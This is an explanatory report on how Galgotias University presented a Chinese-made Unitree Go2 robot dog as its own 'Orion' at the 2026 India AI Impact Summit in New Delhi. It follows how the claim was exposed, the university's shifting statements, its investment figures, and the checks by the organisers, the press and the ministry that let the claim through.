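# The Chinese robot dog presented as Indian-made at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit

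## The summit, the university and the robot's maker

On Tuesday 17 February 2026, a professor from Galgotias University, a private Indian university, told the state broadcaster DD News that the university's Centre of Excellence had made the robot dog on its stand in New Delhi. The university called the machine Orion. Within hours, internet users recognised it as a Unitree Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree Robotics sells from $1,600. On Wednesday the government ordered the university to take down its stand. Roy (2026), in *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display*, cited two government officials who called the incident an embarrassment for India as host.

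### The summit

The incident was embarrassing mostly because of the occasion. The stand was part of the India AI Impact Expo, a trade exhibition that ran alongside the India AI Impact Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI. Both took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, from 16 to 21 February. Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in 2023, followed by Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. New Delhi was the fourth host and the first in the Global South, a term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The name had changed from "safety" summit in Britain to "impact" summit in India, and the agenda had shifted from the dangers of advanced AI towards its uses.

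The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) ran the summit under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that gives Indian developers money and computing power. Jitin Prasada, the ministry's junior minister, told Parliament in March that more than 100 countries took part and 22 heads of state or government came (Rediff, *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo*, 2026). Emmanuel Macron, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also attended. The summit closed with a non-binding declaration endorsed by 92 countries and international organisations.

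Early in the week, visitors and exhibitors complained of long queues, and several exhibitors said thieves had taken products from their stands. The organisers later said the owners had got the products back. On Tuesday, the day of the robot claim, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was still answering questions about the queues.

### What India wanted from it

India's technology industry grew by providing IT services and back-office work to foreign clients, and the country's population is an enormous market for AI developed elsewhere. In *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Rai (2026) argued that India is no longer content with that position and wants to develop the technology itself and help set the rules for it. Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, admires the summit, but his account of the government's aims matches what its leaders said in public. According to Roy, India also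 had a commercial motive, as it was presenting itself as a hub for AI and advanced manufacturing while courting billions of dollars in investment.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi talked about these ambitions largely in terms of where things come from. In his speech on 19 February, published on his official website as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (PMIndia, 2026), he praised the solutions on show at the exhibition as examples of "Made in India strength" and invited the audience to "Design and Develop in India". Officials had ordered Galgotias out of the same exhibition the day before.

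This language reflects the policy of *Atmanirbhar Bharat*, Hindi for "self-reliant India", which Modi announced in May 2020. The idea has since been part of Indian policy on manufacturing, defence and technology. Officials and the press describe products designed or made in India as "indigenous", usually without saying how much of a product has to be Indian.

The government makes its case for domestic AI in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), which its press office, PIB, published on the last day of the expo. The paper argues that public services, companies and citizens will increasingly depend on AI, so a country that only rents foreign systems gives up some of its "strategic autonomy". It also argues that models built on Indian languages and Indian data should serve Indians better. A foreign company could in principle build such models, but only a domestic industry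 addresses the concern about control.

The popular term for that control is "sovereign AI", but people at the summit used it in incompatible ways. Rai takes it to mean the capacity to build and run models on domestic data and computing. Modi, listing national sovereignty among the principles of India's AI vision, said that data belongs to those who generate it. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said complete technological self-containment was unrealistic and that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026), a look back at the week in IIT Madras's magazine, remarked drily that this meant American technology, and that the term was open to interpretation.

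Taken literally, Kratsios's definition gives a university no reason to hide that it bought a good foreign robot to train students. Under the definitions the Indian government favoured, the university would earn no particular credit for buying the robot but a great deal for developing it. Exhibitors therefore had a reason to care whether they described a product as bought or developed.

### The Indian models on show

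The government could point to AI work done in India. On 18 February, the day of the removal, the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI launched two large language models, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B are named for their size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Padmanabhan (2026) reported in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* that the smaller model can take in 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and the larger one 128,000, enough for long documents. At the launch, the company held a conversation with a chatbot in several Indian languages on a basic keypad phone.

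The claim that Sarvam's models are indigenous rests on how the company made them. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on computing that the IndiaAI Mission provided. Many developers instead take a model that somebody else has released and train it a little further, which costs far less. Anyone can download the trained parameters of Sarvam's two models.

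BharatGen launched its own model, Param2, on the same day. BharatGen is a government-funded consortium at IIT Bombay, one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's leading public engineering universities. Param2 has 17 billion parameters and, according to Shaastra, works in 22 Indian languages. The launch announcement, published by Analytics Insight as *BharatGen Unveils 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model* (2026), quotes the consortium's chief executive calling it "a truly sovereign AI initiative". It also credits the American chip company NVIDIA, whose software BharatGen used throughout training. Hardly anyone trains a large model today without foreign chips or tools, and BharatGen was open about using them. Still, the launch shows how much foreign technology a model described as "sovereign" could include as long as its developer disclosed it.

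Sarvam and BharatGen are two of twelve organisations that the government has chosen to develop models on Indian data. PIB puts the support for Sarvam at Rs 246.72 crore, or about 2.5 billion rupees (one crore is 10 million). NewsDrum's *Sovereign AI models available at summit, huge response to event* reports that Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of the event, told reporters on 17 February that the sovereign models matched the big global ones on every measure. The professor introduced Orion to the cameras the same day.

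### The expo and its size

Modi opened the expo on the evening of 16 February. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* (2026) described it in advance as "a national demonstration of AI in action", with ten arenas covering more than 70,000 square metres and thirteen country pavilions. The countries with pavilions included Australia, Japan, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, but not China.

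Software Technology Parks of India (STPI), a body under the IT ministry, organised the expo and let its floor space. Upadhyay (2026), in *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026*, used a right-to-information request to find that the proceeds were about Rs 67 crore (670 million rupees). Deccan Herald's *AI Impact Summit generated Rs 69 cr in revenue* (2026) reports that the government gave the lower house of Parliament a slightly higher figure of Rs 69 crore, which includes services sold along with the space, against spending of Rs 65 crore. Exhibitors' fees therefore roughly covered the cost of the event.

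Startups, established companies, research institutions and technology providers could apply for a stand, according to the website of the India AI Impact Expo. Foreign technology was therefore common on the floor, as were robots. The magazine Shaastra observed that AI is mostly software and gives visitors little to look at, so most pavilions displayed something to draw a crowd. The telecom group Jio showed holograms of Krishna and Arjuna, and Google built a simulated cricket pitch with an AI coach. A walking robot dog could also attract visitors, whoever had made it. The magazine's reporter saw a grandfather with his small grandson asking people where the robots were.

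Official counts of the exhibitors differ. Before the event, PMIndia announced over 300 exhibition pavilions and live demonstrations, plus over 600 startups. During the event, *AI Moves from Labs to Life* (2026), published by NeGD, a division of the IT ministry, reported more than 300 exhibitors from India and over 30 countries. In a reply to the upper house on 27 March, Prasada gave a figure of more than 900 companies, startups and academic participants. That figure may be the sum of the 300 pavilions and 600 startups, but Rediff's report of the reply gives no breakdown.

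The visitor numbers are even less certain. PMIndia expected over 2.5 lakh (250,000) people. On 17 February, Vaishnaw said there had been more than 3 lakh registrations. At the closing press conference on 20 February, he claimed more than 5 lakh visitors, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). Prasada told Parliament that there were approximately 6 lakh. The expo stayed open to the public for an extra day, Saturday, after the press conference, which could explain the difference between the two ministers' figures. Rai, writing four days after the close, gives only about 300,000 participants, close to Vaishnaw's registration figure from 17 February.

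Shaastra reports over five lakh "footfalls", a measure that counts a student who comes on three days three times. If the ministers' totals also count entries, the number of different people who saw the expo was well below 5 or 6 lakh, though the crowd was very large by any of these counts.

### Galgotias University

Suneel Galgotia founded Galgotias University in 2011 and is still its chancellor. The campus is at Dankaur, beside the Yamuna Expressway near Greater Noida, a planned city in Uttar Pradesh, south-east of Delhi. The university teaches engineering, management, law and pharmacy, among other subjects. It is private, unlike the IITs, several of which had space in the same hall. Neha Singh, who spoke to DD News on the university's behalf, was a professor of communications.

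### Unitree Robotics

Unitree, by contrast, makes little besides robots. Wang Xingxing founded the company in 2016, according to KrASIA's *Unitree targets IPO after revenue quadruples on robotics demand*. It is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It became known for four-legged robots, which most people call robot dogs, and later added two-legged humanoids.

Unitree sold shares to the public six months after the summit and had to publish a prospectus, which gives a measure of the scale of its business. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that the company sold 33,294 quadrupeds between 2023 and 2025, or about thirty a day. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) reports that this was nearly 60% of the world market. The percentage deserves more caution than the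 unit sales, because a company selling shares has reason to define its market in its own favour and Xinhua is China's state news agency.

Unitree's revenue grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.70 billion in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from humanoids. In 2023 quadrupeds brought in about 76% of revenue and humanoids under 2%, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026); by 2025 humanoids accounted for more than half. The robot dog at the Galgotias stand thus came from the older side of Unitree's business.

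Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*, put the company's value at the close that day at 341.77 billion yuan, about $50.7 billion. In February it was still unlisted, and the general public in India had less reason to know its name. Engineers were more likely to know it. Roy describes the Go2 as widely used in research and education, so some of the people who watched the clip of Orion had probably worked with the same model.

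## What the university said about the robot and how it was disproved

### The press release

Galgotias promoted the robot in writing as well as on television. On 17 February it issued a press release about the first day at its stand, and several news outlets published it unedited. In The Tribune's version, *Galgotias University Pavilion Emerges as a Key Attraction at AI Impact Summit* (2026), the university calls "ORION, Operational Robotic Intelligence Node" a major crowd puller that had interacted live with delegates and "demonstrated applied robotics and intelligent systems integration". The release does not mention Unitree.

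The university presented the robot as part of a Rs 350 crore (3.5 billion rupee) AI "ecosystem" that also included a supercomputer, semiconductor and drone laboratories, and startups from its incubator. Dhruv Galgotia, the university's chief executive, said summits were a chance to "demonstrate not just vision but capability".

The release is best described as misleading by omission. Nobody has shown that any sentence in it about ORION is false, and it did not say that the university had designed or built the robot; the outright false statement was made on camera. But the release gave the robot a new name and left out the maker, even though it credited students with the apps on show and named NVIDIA as the source of the university's computing power. A reader with no other information would probably have taken ORION for the university's own work, especially since it appeared next to a quotation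 about capability. Naming the maker would have changed that conclusion.

### The interview

Neha Singh introduced the robot to DD News as Orion. "This has been developed by the Centre of Excellence at the Galgotias University," she said, according to ThePrint's *Galgotias takes a U-turn on Chinese robodog* (2026). She added that Galgotias was the first private university investing more than Rs 350 crore in AI. According to Outlook Business' *Galgotias University Expelled From India AI Summit Amid Chinese Robodog Controversy* (2026), she also said that Orion could do surveillance and monitoring and was free to move around the campus.

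Singh may not have been the only person to make the claim. Newslaundry's *From Orion to TJ* (2026) reports that "a representative and a professor" told DD News and the news agency PTI that the university had developed the robot. NDTV's *After Chinese Robot Dogs Row, Another Galgotias Claim Questioned Online* also describes a video of university representatives and a separate interview clip of a professor. A second speaker would make it much harder to blame the claim on one person's mistake, as the university later did. However, neither outlet names a second speaker, and both could be describing two recordings of Singh.

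### How people recognised the robot

StratNews Global's *Robotic Dog Borrowed Bite* (2026) reports that as the clip spread on X, users identified the machine by sharing screenshots of the interview, product listings and side-by-side photographs. This was easy because Unitree had been selling the same body since 2023.

According to the repair site iFixit's guide, *Unitree Go2*, the robot can be identified by a pair of cameras and sensors at the front, a spinning lidar unit on its "chin", which measures distance with laser light, and the name "Go2" on the side of its body. The fact-checking site Alt News (2026) published a comparison of Orion with the Go2. Newslaundry spotted the Go2 marking on the head of another robot at the expo, which the IT company Wipro was showing. Singh told reporters the next day that Orion's "main branding is still on it."

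Online shops in India were selling the Go2 for Rs 2–3 lakh (200,000 to 300,000 rupees), so anyone could compare the robot with a listing. The university confirmed the robot's origin on Tuesday evening, when it wrote on X that it had "recently acquired" it from Unitree. This ruled out the possibility that the university had built a copy, which the matching body alone could not do. After that, the only serious dispute was over what the university had claimed.

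### "Neither have we claimed"

In its first statement, quoted at length in The Wire (2026), the university said it brought technology to its campus from the United States, China, Singapore and elsewhere because "exposure creates vision". It called the robot "a classroom in motion" and said students were experimenting with it and testing its limits. It then said, "Galgotias has not built this robodog, neither have we claimed."

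Late that night the university posted a second statement, which NDTV's *Propaganda Campaign* reproduces. The university said its faculty and students were "deeply pained by the propaganda campaign against our university" and that such negativity could harm students' morale. It said it taught robot programming so that students could learn AI skills with "globally available tools and resources".

Galgotias truthfully admitted that it had not built the robot. It also denied ever having claimed that it had, which Alt News called "a plain falsehood", and the interview supports that verdict. The university gave no evidence of a campaign. Some people who shared the clip were certainly hostile to the university or the government, but the clip showed the university's own representative answering a state broadcaster.

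On Wednesday, several members of staff defended the university by arguing that Singh had said "developed", not "built" or "manufactured". Aishwarya Shrivastava, another professor, told the news agency ANI that the university had never claimed to have manufactured the robot, which was only part of its AI investment. Singh told reporters that "development doesn't mean designing and manufacturing".

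The registrar, Nitin Kumar Gaur, made the same argument in ANI's *We didn't develop it, was purchased for student research* (2026). He called the affair "a jumble of two words, develop, and development" and said the university had not developed the robot but had "worked on its development".

Developing a product is different from manufacturing it. Many companies develop products that other companies manufacture, and a laboratory can do development work on a robot it has bought, for instance by writing software for it. Researchers often buy a Go2 for this purpose. If Singh had said that the centre was developing applications for a Unitree robot, the exhibit would have been respectable.

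But she said that the centre had developed the robot, and developing a robot normally includes designing it. The registrar contradicted her by saying "We didn't develop it". In their quoted defence, staff also talked about students' research and experiments only in general terms, and did not describe a program, sensor or project that the university had added to the robot.

Singh's account on Wednesday was not very consistent. She denied claiming that the robot was "ours, Indian, or Galgotian", although she had said on camera that a centre at Galgotias had developed it. She also suggested that noise or lack of time had kept her from explaining properly, and pointed out that she taught communications in the School of Management, not AI. In ThePrint's *Galgotias University calls Professor Neha Singh ‘ill-informed’* (2026), she says, "I take accountability that perhaps, I did not communicate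 it properly," and recalls speaking quickly and very enthusiastically.

This last explanation is the most believable, because someone without an engineering background who is talking fast to a television crew could easily choose the wrong verb. But her remark about the meaning of "development" weakens this explanation, because she was defending the verb instead of withdrawing it.

The visible branding also counts somewhat in favour of her and the university, because anyone planning a careful deception would probably have covered up the product's name. But a visitor who didn't already know what a Go2 is would learn very little from a small "Go2" on the body, and the university was promoting the robot as Orion.

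### The apology

At 5.04 pm on Wednesday, after leaving the expo, the university apologised "profusely" for the confusion. It said that its representative at the pavilion was "ill-informed" and "not aware of the technical origins of the product". It also said that she had given incorrect information "in her enthusiasm of being on camera" and was not authorised to speak to the press. The university denied any "institutional intent to misrepresent this innovation".

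The registrar signed the apology, which stated that Singh had given false information. About three and a half hours earlier, at 1.32 pm, ANI had published his defence of the wording, in which he suggested that she might have confused two words. The apology was more accurate than that defence. It was the first statement in which the university admitted that the claim was wrong, and also the first in which it blamed her.

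Singh may well not have known where the robot came from. If so, the apology does not explain whether a colleague, a briefing or her own assumption led her to believe that the Centre of Excellence had developed it. The university itself certainly knew the origin, because it named Unitree on Tuesday evening, yet the registrar was still telling ANI on Wednesday that "maybe" the robot could have come from China.

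The claim that she lacked authorisation is harder to check. She may have broken a university rule about who could talk to journalists. But she was staffing the university's stand at a public exhibition, and ThePrint, in a separate report (2026), describes her as representing the university in AI and robotics initiatives. The robot's name and the Rs 350 crore figure she gave DD News were also both in the university's press release. Two days after the apology, the university said it had not suspended her, according to NDTV's *Galgotias University* (2026).

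Even if Singh spoke to DD News without permission, that would explain only the interview. The press release went out in the university's name and quoted its chief executive, not Singh. It used the robot's new name, spelled out an acronym for it and left out the manufacturer. The university was therefore responsible for presenting the robot misleadingly, whatever Singh said in the interview.

It is less clear whether the university intended to mislead. Laboratories often name robots they have bought, and publicity departments often leave out suppliers. The press release did not claim that the university had developed ORION, and the university acknowledged Unitree within hours of the first complaints. But it had named NVIDIA, a supplier whose name adds prestige, and its apology still called the robot "this innovation". Most likely, the university was content to let visitors assume the robot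 was its own work but had not planned for anyone to say so on television. That is less serious than deliberate fraud, for which there is no good evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the university's claim of "no institutional intent to misrepresent".

### The drone soccer arena

By Wednesday people were checking the university's other exhibits. Alt News reported that in another part of the DD News interview, Singh had presented what she called India's first drone soccer arena. In drone soccer, two teams fly small drones encased in protective cages and score by steering one through the other side's hoop.

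NDTV and The Wire both reported that the university claimed to have built a soccer drone from scratch, but the words they quote are vaguer. The speaker, whom they describe only as a university employee, talks of going "from the end-to-end engineering to the application" and mentions a simulation laboratory and an arena, which the speaker calls India's first for soccer on a campus. Alt News understood this to mean that the university had done all the engineering itself. That is the natural reading, particularly straight after the claim about Orion, but the speaker could also have meant that students learn every stage, from engineering a drone to flying it.

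Alt News ran a reverse image search that led to Helsel Group, a South Korean company that specialises in drone sports, and to a product called the Striker V3 ARF. Social media users had named the same model, which sells in India for around Rs 40,000. ARF stands for "almost ready to fly", meaning that the drone comes as a semi-assembled kit for the buyer to finish. Students at Galgotias could honestly have said they put such a drone together, though that involves much less than engineering one from end to end.

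The drone's identification is weaker than the robot's. Alt News found a close resemblance, but the university has not confirmed buying the drone from Helsel, whereas it did confirm buying the robot from Unitree. The Observer Post reported soon after the removal that the university had given no detailed answer about the drone. The claim to have India's first such arena is a separate matter, since the arena could be the first even if its drones are Korean.

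The drone claim shows that the trouble with the interview went beyond one badly chosen verb. But if Alt News is right that Singh was the speaker, the claim adds little to the case against the university as a whole, because the same person made both claims in the same interview. The press release mentions a Drone Intelligence Lab but not a soccer drone.

### What the Rs 350 crore was

In both the interview and the press release, the university gave Rs 350 crore as its total investment in AI, but many people who mocked it thought it had claimed to have spent that sum on the robot. One post on X by Prashant Kanojia, reproduced by The Wire, compared the sum with a market price of $2,800. Kerala Kaumudi's *Power cut off at Galgotias stall* (2026) reports that the university paid Rs 2.5 lakh for the robot, about 0.007% of Rs 350 crore.

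Whether the university really invested Rs 350 crore in AI is harder to determine. An earlier press release, published by The Tribune as *Galgotias University Places a INR 350+ Crore Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest description. In it, the university says it "has invested and deployed" the money, and calls this the largest AI investment by any private university in India. It lists a new AI complex, centres of excellence with partners including NVIDIA, Tata Technologies and HCLTech, and an NVIDIA DGX H200, a powerful computer for training AI models, but gives no price for any of them. Singh and her colleagues instead said the university "is investing" the sum, which could include money it had not yet spent.

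The only itemised spending on public record is much smaller. CRN India's *India’s first AI learning centre launched at Galgotias University* reports that a supplier, Delta IT Network, built an AI teaching laboratory there, and puts the infrastructure at Rs 23 crore. The article gives the same figure for the supplier's completed IT projects at the university, a total the supplier expected to pass Rs 50 crore within 18 months. It is unclear how much of this was for AI, because the supplier had also delivered ordinary desktops, classroom displays and the campus network.

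The supplier's chief executive gave a similar figure of around Rs 20 crore of AI-ready equipment over two years in an interview with Akanksha Gaur, *With The Infrastructure In Place, It Is Now Up To Students, Faculty*. The interview also gives a value of more than Rs 84 crore for three of the laboratory's servers, which is probably a mistake because it is four times his total for the equipment. The robot cost about as much as one of the laboratory's 60 workstations, which are worth Rs 2.5 lakh each.

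The DGX H200 would account for only a small part of the difference. Texas A&M University announced that its parent university system had paid $45 million for a cluster of 760 NVIDIA processors, or about $59,000 each. At that rate, a DGX H200, which contains eight processors, would cost about $470,000, or a little over Rs 4 crore at 90 rupees to the dollar. This estimate is rough because prices and import costs differ, and Galgotias may own more than one machine. But the laboratory and a single DGX H200 would together cost less than Rs 30 crore, under a tenth of the claimed amount.

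An outlay of Rs 350 crore would have been a very large jump from the university's earlier spending on its engineering courses, which it had to report for the government's university rankings. According to NIRF's *Data Submitted by Institution for India Rankings '2025'* (2025), it spent Rs 3.4 crore on new laboratory equipment and software in 2021–22, Rs 8.6 crore in 2022–23 and Rs 10.1 crore in 2023–24. Library purchases, workshops and other academic assets bring the three-year total to about Rs 35 crore. These figures do not disprove the claim, because they leave out buildings and stop in March 2024, before much of the AI spending is likely to have taken place.

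The society that owns Galgotias University could perhaps have afforded an investment of Rs 350 crore. Infomerics Ratings' *Smt. Shakuntala Educational and Welfare Society* (2025) assessed the credit of this registered society, which also runs three colleges. In the year to March 2024 the society had an income of Rs 484 crore and a profit of Rs 159 crore. Its net worth was Rs 395 crore, and in January 2025 it held Rs 216 crore in cash. The investment would take up more than two years of profit at that level, which is possible if the society spread it out or borrowed. The rating agency also looked at the society's projections up to March 2027, and its published note does not mention an AI programme of this size. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the note is short and mainly concerns a Rs 50 crore overdraft.

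Publicity about the university has been unreliable even on student numbers. CRN India says it has more than 45,000 students, whereas Infomerics Ratings counted 20,524 in 2023–24 across all the society's institutions. Most of the Rs 350 crore could still be real if it includes the AI complex, equipment that partner companies contributed and spending planned for later years. The society's audited accounts for the two years after March 2024 would show how much of it the society had spent.

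## How the exhibit got past the organisers, the press and the ministry

The organisers rented the university a stand, a television reporter filmed the robot there, and the ministry behind the summit shared the footage. There is no sign that any of them asked who made the robot, though all of them could have found out. Internet users then identified it within hours of seeing it on video.

### Booking the stand

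STPI, the organiser, hired an event company to build the expo and help sell exhibition space. Under STPI's *Request for Proposal from India-Based Event Management Company*, the company would earn a commission on space sold to private and state-owned exhibitors, but a sale counted only once the exhibitor had paid in full and STPI had issued an allotment letter. STPI's *Responses to Queries with Addendum 2* (2025) set the commission at 6% of the revenue if the company sold between 6,000 and 12,000 square metres, and 12% if it sold more.

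This is an ordinary way to fill a trade fair, but it gave the company a reason to sell space and no reason to check what exhibitors would show. The tender asked for the "right mix of participants" from chosen sectors, countries and Indian states, but that requirement didn't cover what they exhibited.

Exhibitors applied through an online form. According to The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Expo 2026*, published while registration was open, the organisers would review each form, confirm by email and then send details of the stand and its cost. STPI said in the right-to-information reply Upadhyay obtained that it had allotted space first come, first served, as far as the floor plan allowed.

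So there was some kind of review, but Vibes of India's *First-Come, First-Served, No Questions Asked* (2026) reports that nobody formally vetted what institutions planned to display. The organisers' rules for exhibitors suggest that they checked the applicants but not their exhibits, which would reconcile the two accounts.

### The exhibitor manual

Those rules are in a 27-page manual that was compulsory for everyone with a stand. Pandey (2026) circulated a copy to colleges in Uttar Pradesh in *Call for Nominations of AI-Based Startups for Exhibition*. Pandey is the vice-chancellor of Dr. A.P.J. Abdul Kalam Technical University (AKTU), a state university that had its own pavilion at the expo.

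Most of the manual is about construction, wiring and fire safety. It limits the height of walls and bans helium balloons, velvet banners and cooking. It has no rules about who must have made an exhibit or how exhibitors should describe it.

Several of its rules should still have alerted the organisers to the robot. Ready-built stands went up to only 18 square metres, so Galgotias, which had 155, must have rented bare floor and built its own stand. Exhibitors who did this had to submit drawings by 31 January, including the layout of their exhibits, and wait for approval. Anyone demonstrating equipment also had to send the organisers full written details of "any working exhibits involving moving parts, naked flame, lasers or other dangers". The Go2 has both moving parts and a laser scanner.

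A full description of the robot would normally have included its maker and model, but it is not publicly known whether Galgotias sent such a description. If it did, the official who read it would have been considering the risk of injury to visitors. Naming the robot as a Unitree Go2 would have been acceptable, since the manual did not bar foreign products.

The manual also told exhibitors that the organisers would inspect all displays during the set-up days. That inspection may have missed the robot, because exhibitors had to finish their stands by Sunday 15 February but could still bring in new items before opening each morning. The tender also provided for guards to screen exhibits as part of the venue's security.

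These checks were unlikely to stop the exhibit, because the manual had no rule against displaying a Chinese robot. The problem was what the university told people about the robot, and the organisers could have learned most of that only by visiting the stand or watching the news.

Exhibitors also had to give whoever took possession of their stand a letter stating that this person would be "responsible for the booth and the exhibits on display". The clause was probably about loss and damage, not accuracy. But if Galgotias complied, it had named someone as responsible for the robot before the expo opened. The university has not said publicly whether that person was Singh.

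### Whether the university broke the terms

An unnamed official quoted by Vibes of India said the organisers had assumed participants would regulate themselves and not display products they had no claim over. He said they had planned the expo to international standards and had not told exhibitors what they could show. A second official, associated with the IT ministry, said the government had wanted only original work on display. An executive at an AI company said the misrepresentation violated the terms exhibitors accepted when they signed up.

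The manual does not support the executive's claim. But exhibitors registered through an online portal that may have had its own conditions, so the executive could still be right. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, also said exhibitors had to follow "a set code", according to Alt News, but neither he nor the executive cited a clause.

"Original work" was probably never a condition of taking part. Many exhibitors used bought-in technology to attract visitors, and the organisers would have had to announce a rule against it. The second official was more likely describing what the government had hoped for. The government had advertised the expo as a national demonstration of AI but rented out space as at any trade fair. A visitor who had read only the advertising could reasonably assume that somebody had selected the exhibits.

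Because no rule covered origin, the legal basis for removing Galgotias is also less clear than the moral one. Under the manual, the organisers could seal a stand if the exhibitor violated "any rules", and their reading of any ambiguous passage was final. The manual also provided for arbitration in New Delhi, where the university could have asked which rule it had broken, but it apologised instead.

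AKTU took more care over its own pavilion. AKTU's *Call for Nominations of AI-Based Startups for Exhibition* (2026) went out a day before Pandey's version of the letter and put the pavilion at stalls 6.3 and 6.4 in Hall 6, the same hall as Galgotias. The university offered free places to startups from its affiliated colleges. Each college could nominate up to two startups whose core innovation was based on AI, with preference for those that had working prototypes or products already in use. The call asked colleges to send only high-quality nominations because of the event's national and international visibility, and a team at AKTU would screen them.

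This was mainly a test of quality, and the letter included no question about who had built a startup's hardware. Colleges had less than a week to apply, so the screening may have been hurried, and a renamed Chinese robot could conceivably have got through. But a team choosing between prototypes would probably have asked each startup what it had made. At the Galgotias stand, it was left to the university to establish who had made the exhibits.

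STPI could hardly have investigated every product from more than 900 participants, but it could have asked exhibitors, with one extra line on a form, to name the manufacturer of any hardware they planned to demonstrate. Galgotias would probably have answered truthfully, since it publicly named Unitree on the evening of the interview. The ministry would then have had a record to check before it promoted the robot.

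### The size and price of the stand

After the university left, people began to ask why its stand had been so big. The Tribune's *Bigger than IITs’, Galgotias’ stall raises eyebrows days after exit* (2026) compared the university's 155 square metres with the space given to five other institutions. IIT Bombay and IIT Madras had 35 square metres each, IIT Kharagpur had 24, and IIT Gandhinagar and the Airawat Research Foundation, which is linked to IIT Kanpur, had 18 each. Galgotias had about a fifth more space than all five combined.

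The comparison is striking, but as Shaastra noted, it covers only that hall, and the expo had ten arenas. Some reports also name the wrong institutes. LatestLY's *Galgotias University Secures Larger Booth Than 4 IITs Combined* (2026), for example, lists IIT Delhi, which is not in the floor figures.

The organisers said they had rented out space in order of booking, without judging the merit of institutions or giving priority to the IITs. Critics replied that this favours institutions that can decide quickly, because a large public institute may need several internal approvals before it can commit.

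Booking early gives an exhibitor a good choice of space, but the size of a stand also depends on how much space the exhibitor wants to pay for. LatestLY reports that Galgotias applied early and chose a larger package. It is a weak source because it was summarising another outlet's work, but the floor plans fit its account. The plan of 23 January puts Galgotias on plots 6.28 and 6.34, and an earlier plan from December shows plots of 81 and 74 square metres, which add up to exactly 155. The university therefore seems to have joined two plots. Neither The Tribune nor Vibes of India mentions an IIT that asked for more space and failed to get it.

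Both outlets put the price at Rs 9,000 per square metre. At that rate, the space for the stand cost Rs 13.95 lakh (about 1.4 million rupees), or roughly Rs 16.5 lakh with 18% tax, before electricity and construction. That is more than five times the robot's reported price of Rs 2.5 lakh.

The brochure AKTU circulated, which was addressed to academic institutions, lists bare floor space at Rs 18,000 per square metre. But STPI had told bidders to expect a general selling price of around Rs 25,000, down from the Rs 30,000–35,000 in its original tender.

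The Tribune calls Rs 9,000 per square metre a uniform rate for exhibitors, while Vibes of India calls it the academic rate. Vibes of India is probably right, because other exhibitors must have paid a good deal more. STPI earned about Rs 67 crore from selling space, which at Rs 9,000 would have meant selling more than 74,000 square metres. The whole expo covered little more than 70,000, including aisles, stages and food courts.

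The remaining discrepancy is that one academic price is exactly half the other. STPI most likely halved the price for universities after printing the brochure, since the tender allowed it to set discounts. AKTU was still sending out the higher price on 24 January, three weeks before the opening, so STPI may have made the cut late, or the sales staff may have offered it only in negotiation.

The discount saved Galgotias almost Rs 14 lakh. It was not improper if every university got it, and The Tribune found no indication of preferential pricing. A list of what each academic exhibitor paid would show whether the discount was the same for all of them. STPI did not supply even a list of floor areas when Upadhyay filed a request asking how it had distributed the space. It pointed to the expo's website and said it kept no other compiled data.

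### Television and the news agencies

DD News gave the claim its first large audience. As the robot performed, the channel's reporter called it a "cute little robot" and "quite naughty". After describing the stand's student apps, 3D printer, drone and startups, he told viewers that universities like this one were pioneering AI education that would help make India a developed country by 2047, the government's target date. Newslaundry criticised him for never checking whether the robot was on sale online.

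The claim that a private university had developed a fluently walking robot was surprising enough to warrant a follow-up question, such as who had made the motors. The name "Go2" was also on the robot's body. Reporters at a crowded exhibition have little time at each stand, and they normally take a professor's word for what her university has done. But this reporter did more than repeat Singh's claims, adding his own praise at the end. DD News later deleted the video, according to Alt News, though copies stayed online.

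NewsVoir, a press release distribution service, supplied the university's release to news agencies, and both PTI and ANI carried it. The release that The Tribune published also appeared on ThePrint, which took it automatically from ANI's feed. ANI had labelled it an advertorial and disclaimed responsibility for the content, and ThePrint added its own disclaimer. Both notices appeared at the end, below the university's account of its rankings.

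The release did not include the false claim, but these outlets made the name Orion look established by publishing the release. Someone who saw the interview and searched for the robot could have found the name on several news sites, all of which had copied it from the university's text. ThePrint's copy was still online on 21 February, three days after the apology, while the site's own reporters were covering the scandal.

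### The ministry's posts

The ministry's official X account posted a video with part of the DD News report on the robot. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, shared pictures of a robot dog in a post praising "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is the Hindi name for India). Both posts later disappeared, but Alt News described them and linked to an archived copy of the ministry's post.

Vaishnaw may not have meant to say that the robot was Indian. "Sovereign models" usually meant language models such as Sarvam's, which he had been promoting that week. But most people who saw the pictures beside those words would have thought he was calling the robot Indian.

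The ministry's post was the worse mistake. STPI, which held the booking papers, is part of the ministry, so the ministry was better placed than any journalist to ask the university about the robot. Viewers also had reason to treat a post from the host as confirmation. But the ministry was relying on DD News, which was relying on Singh, so every official account that shared the footage was depending on one person's word.

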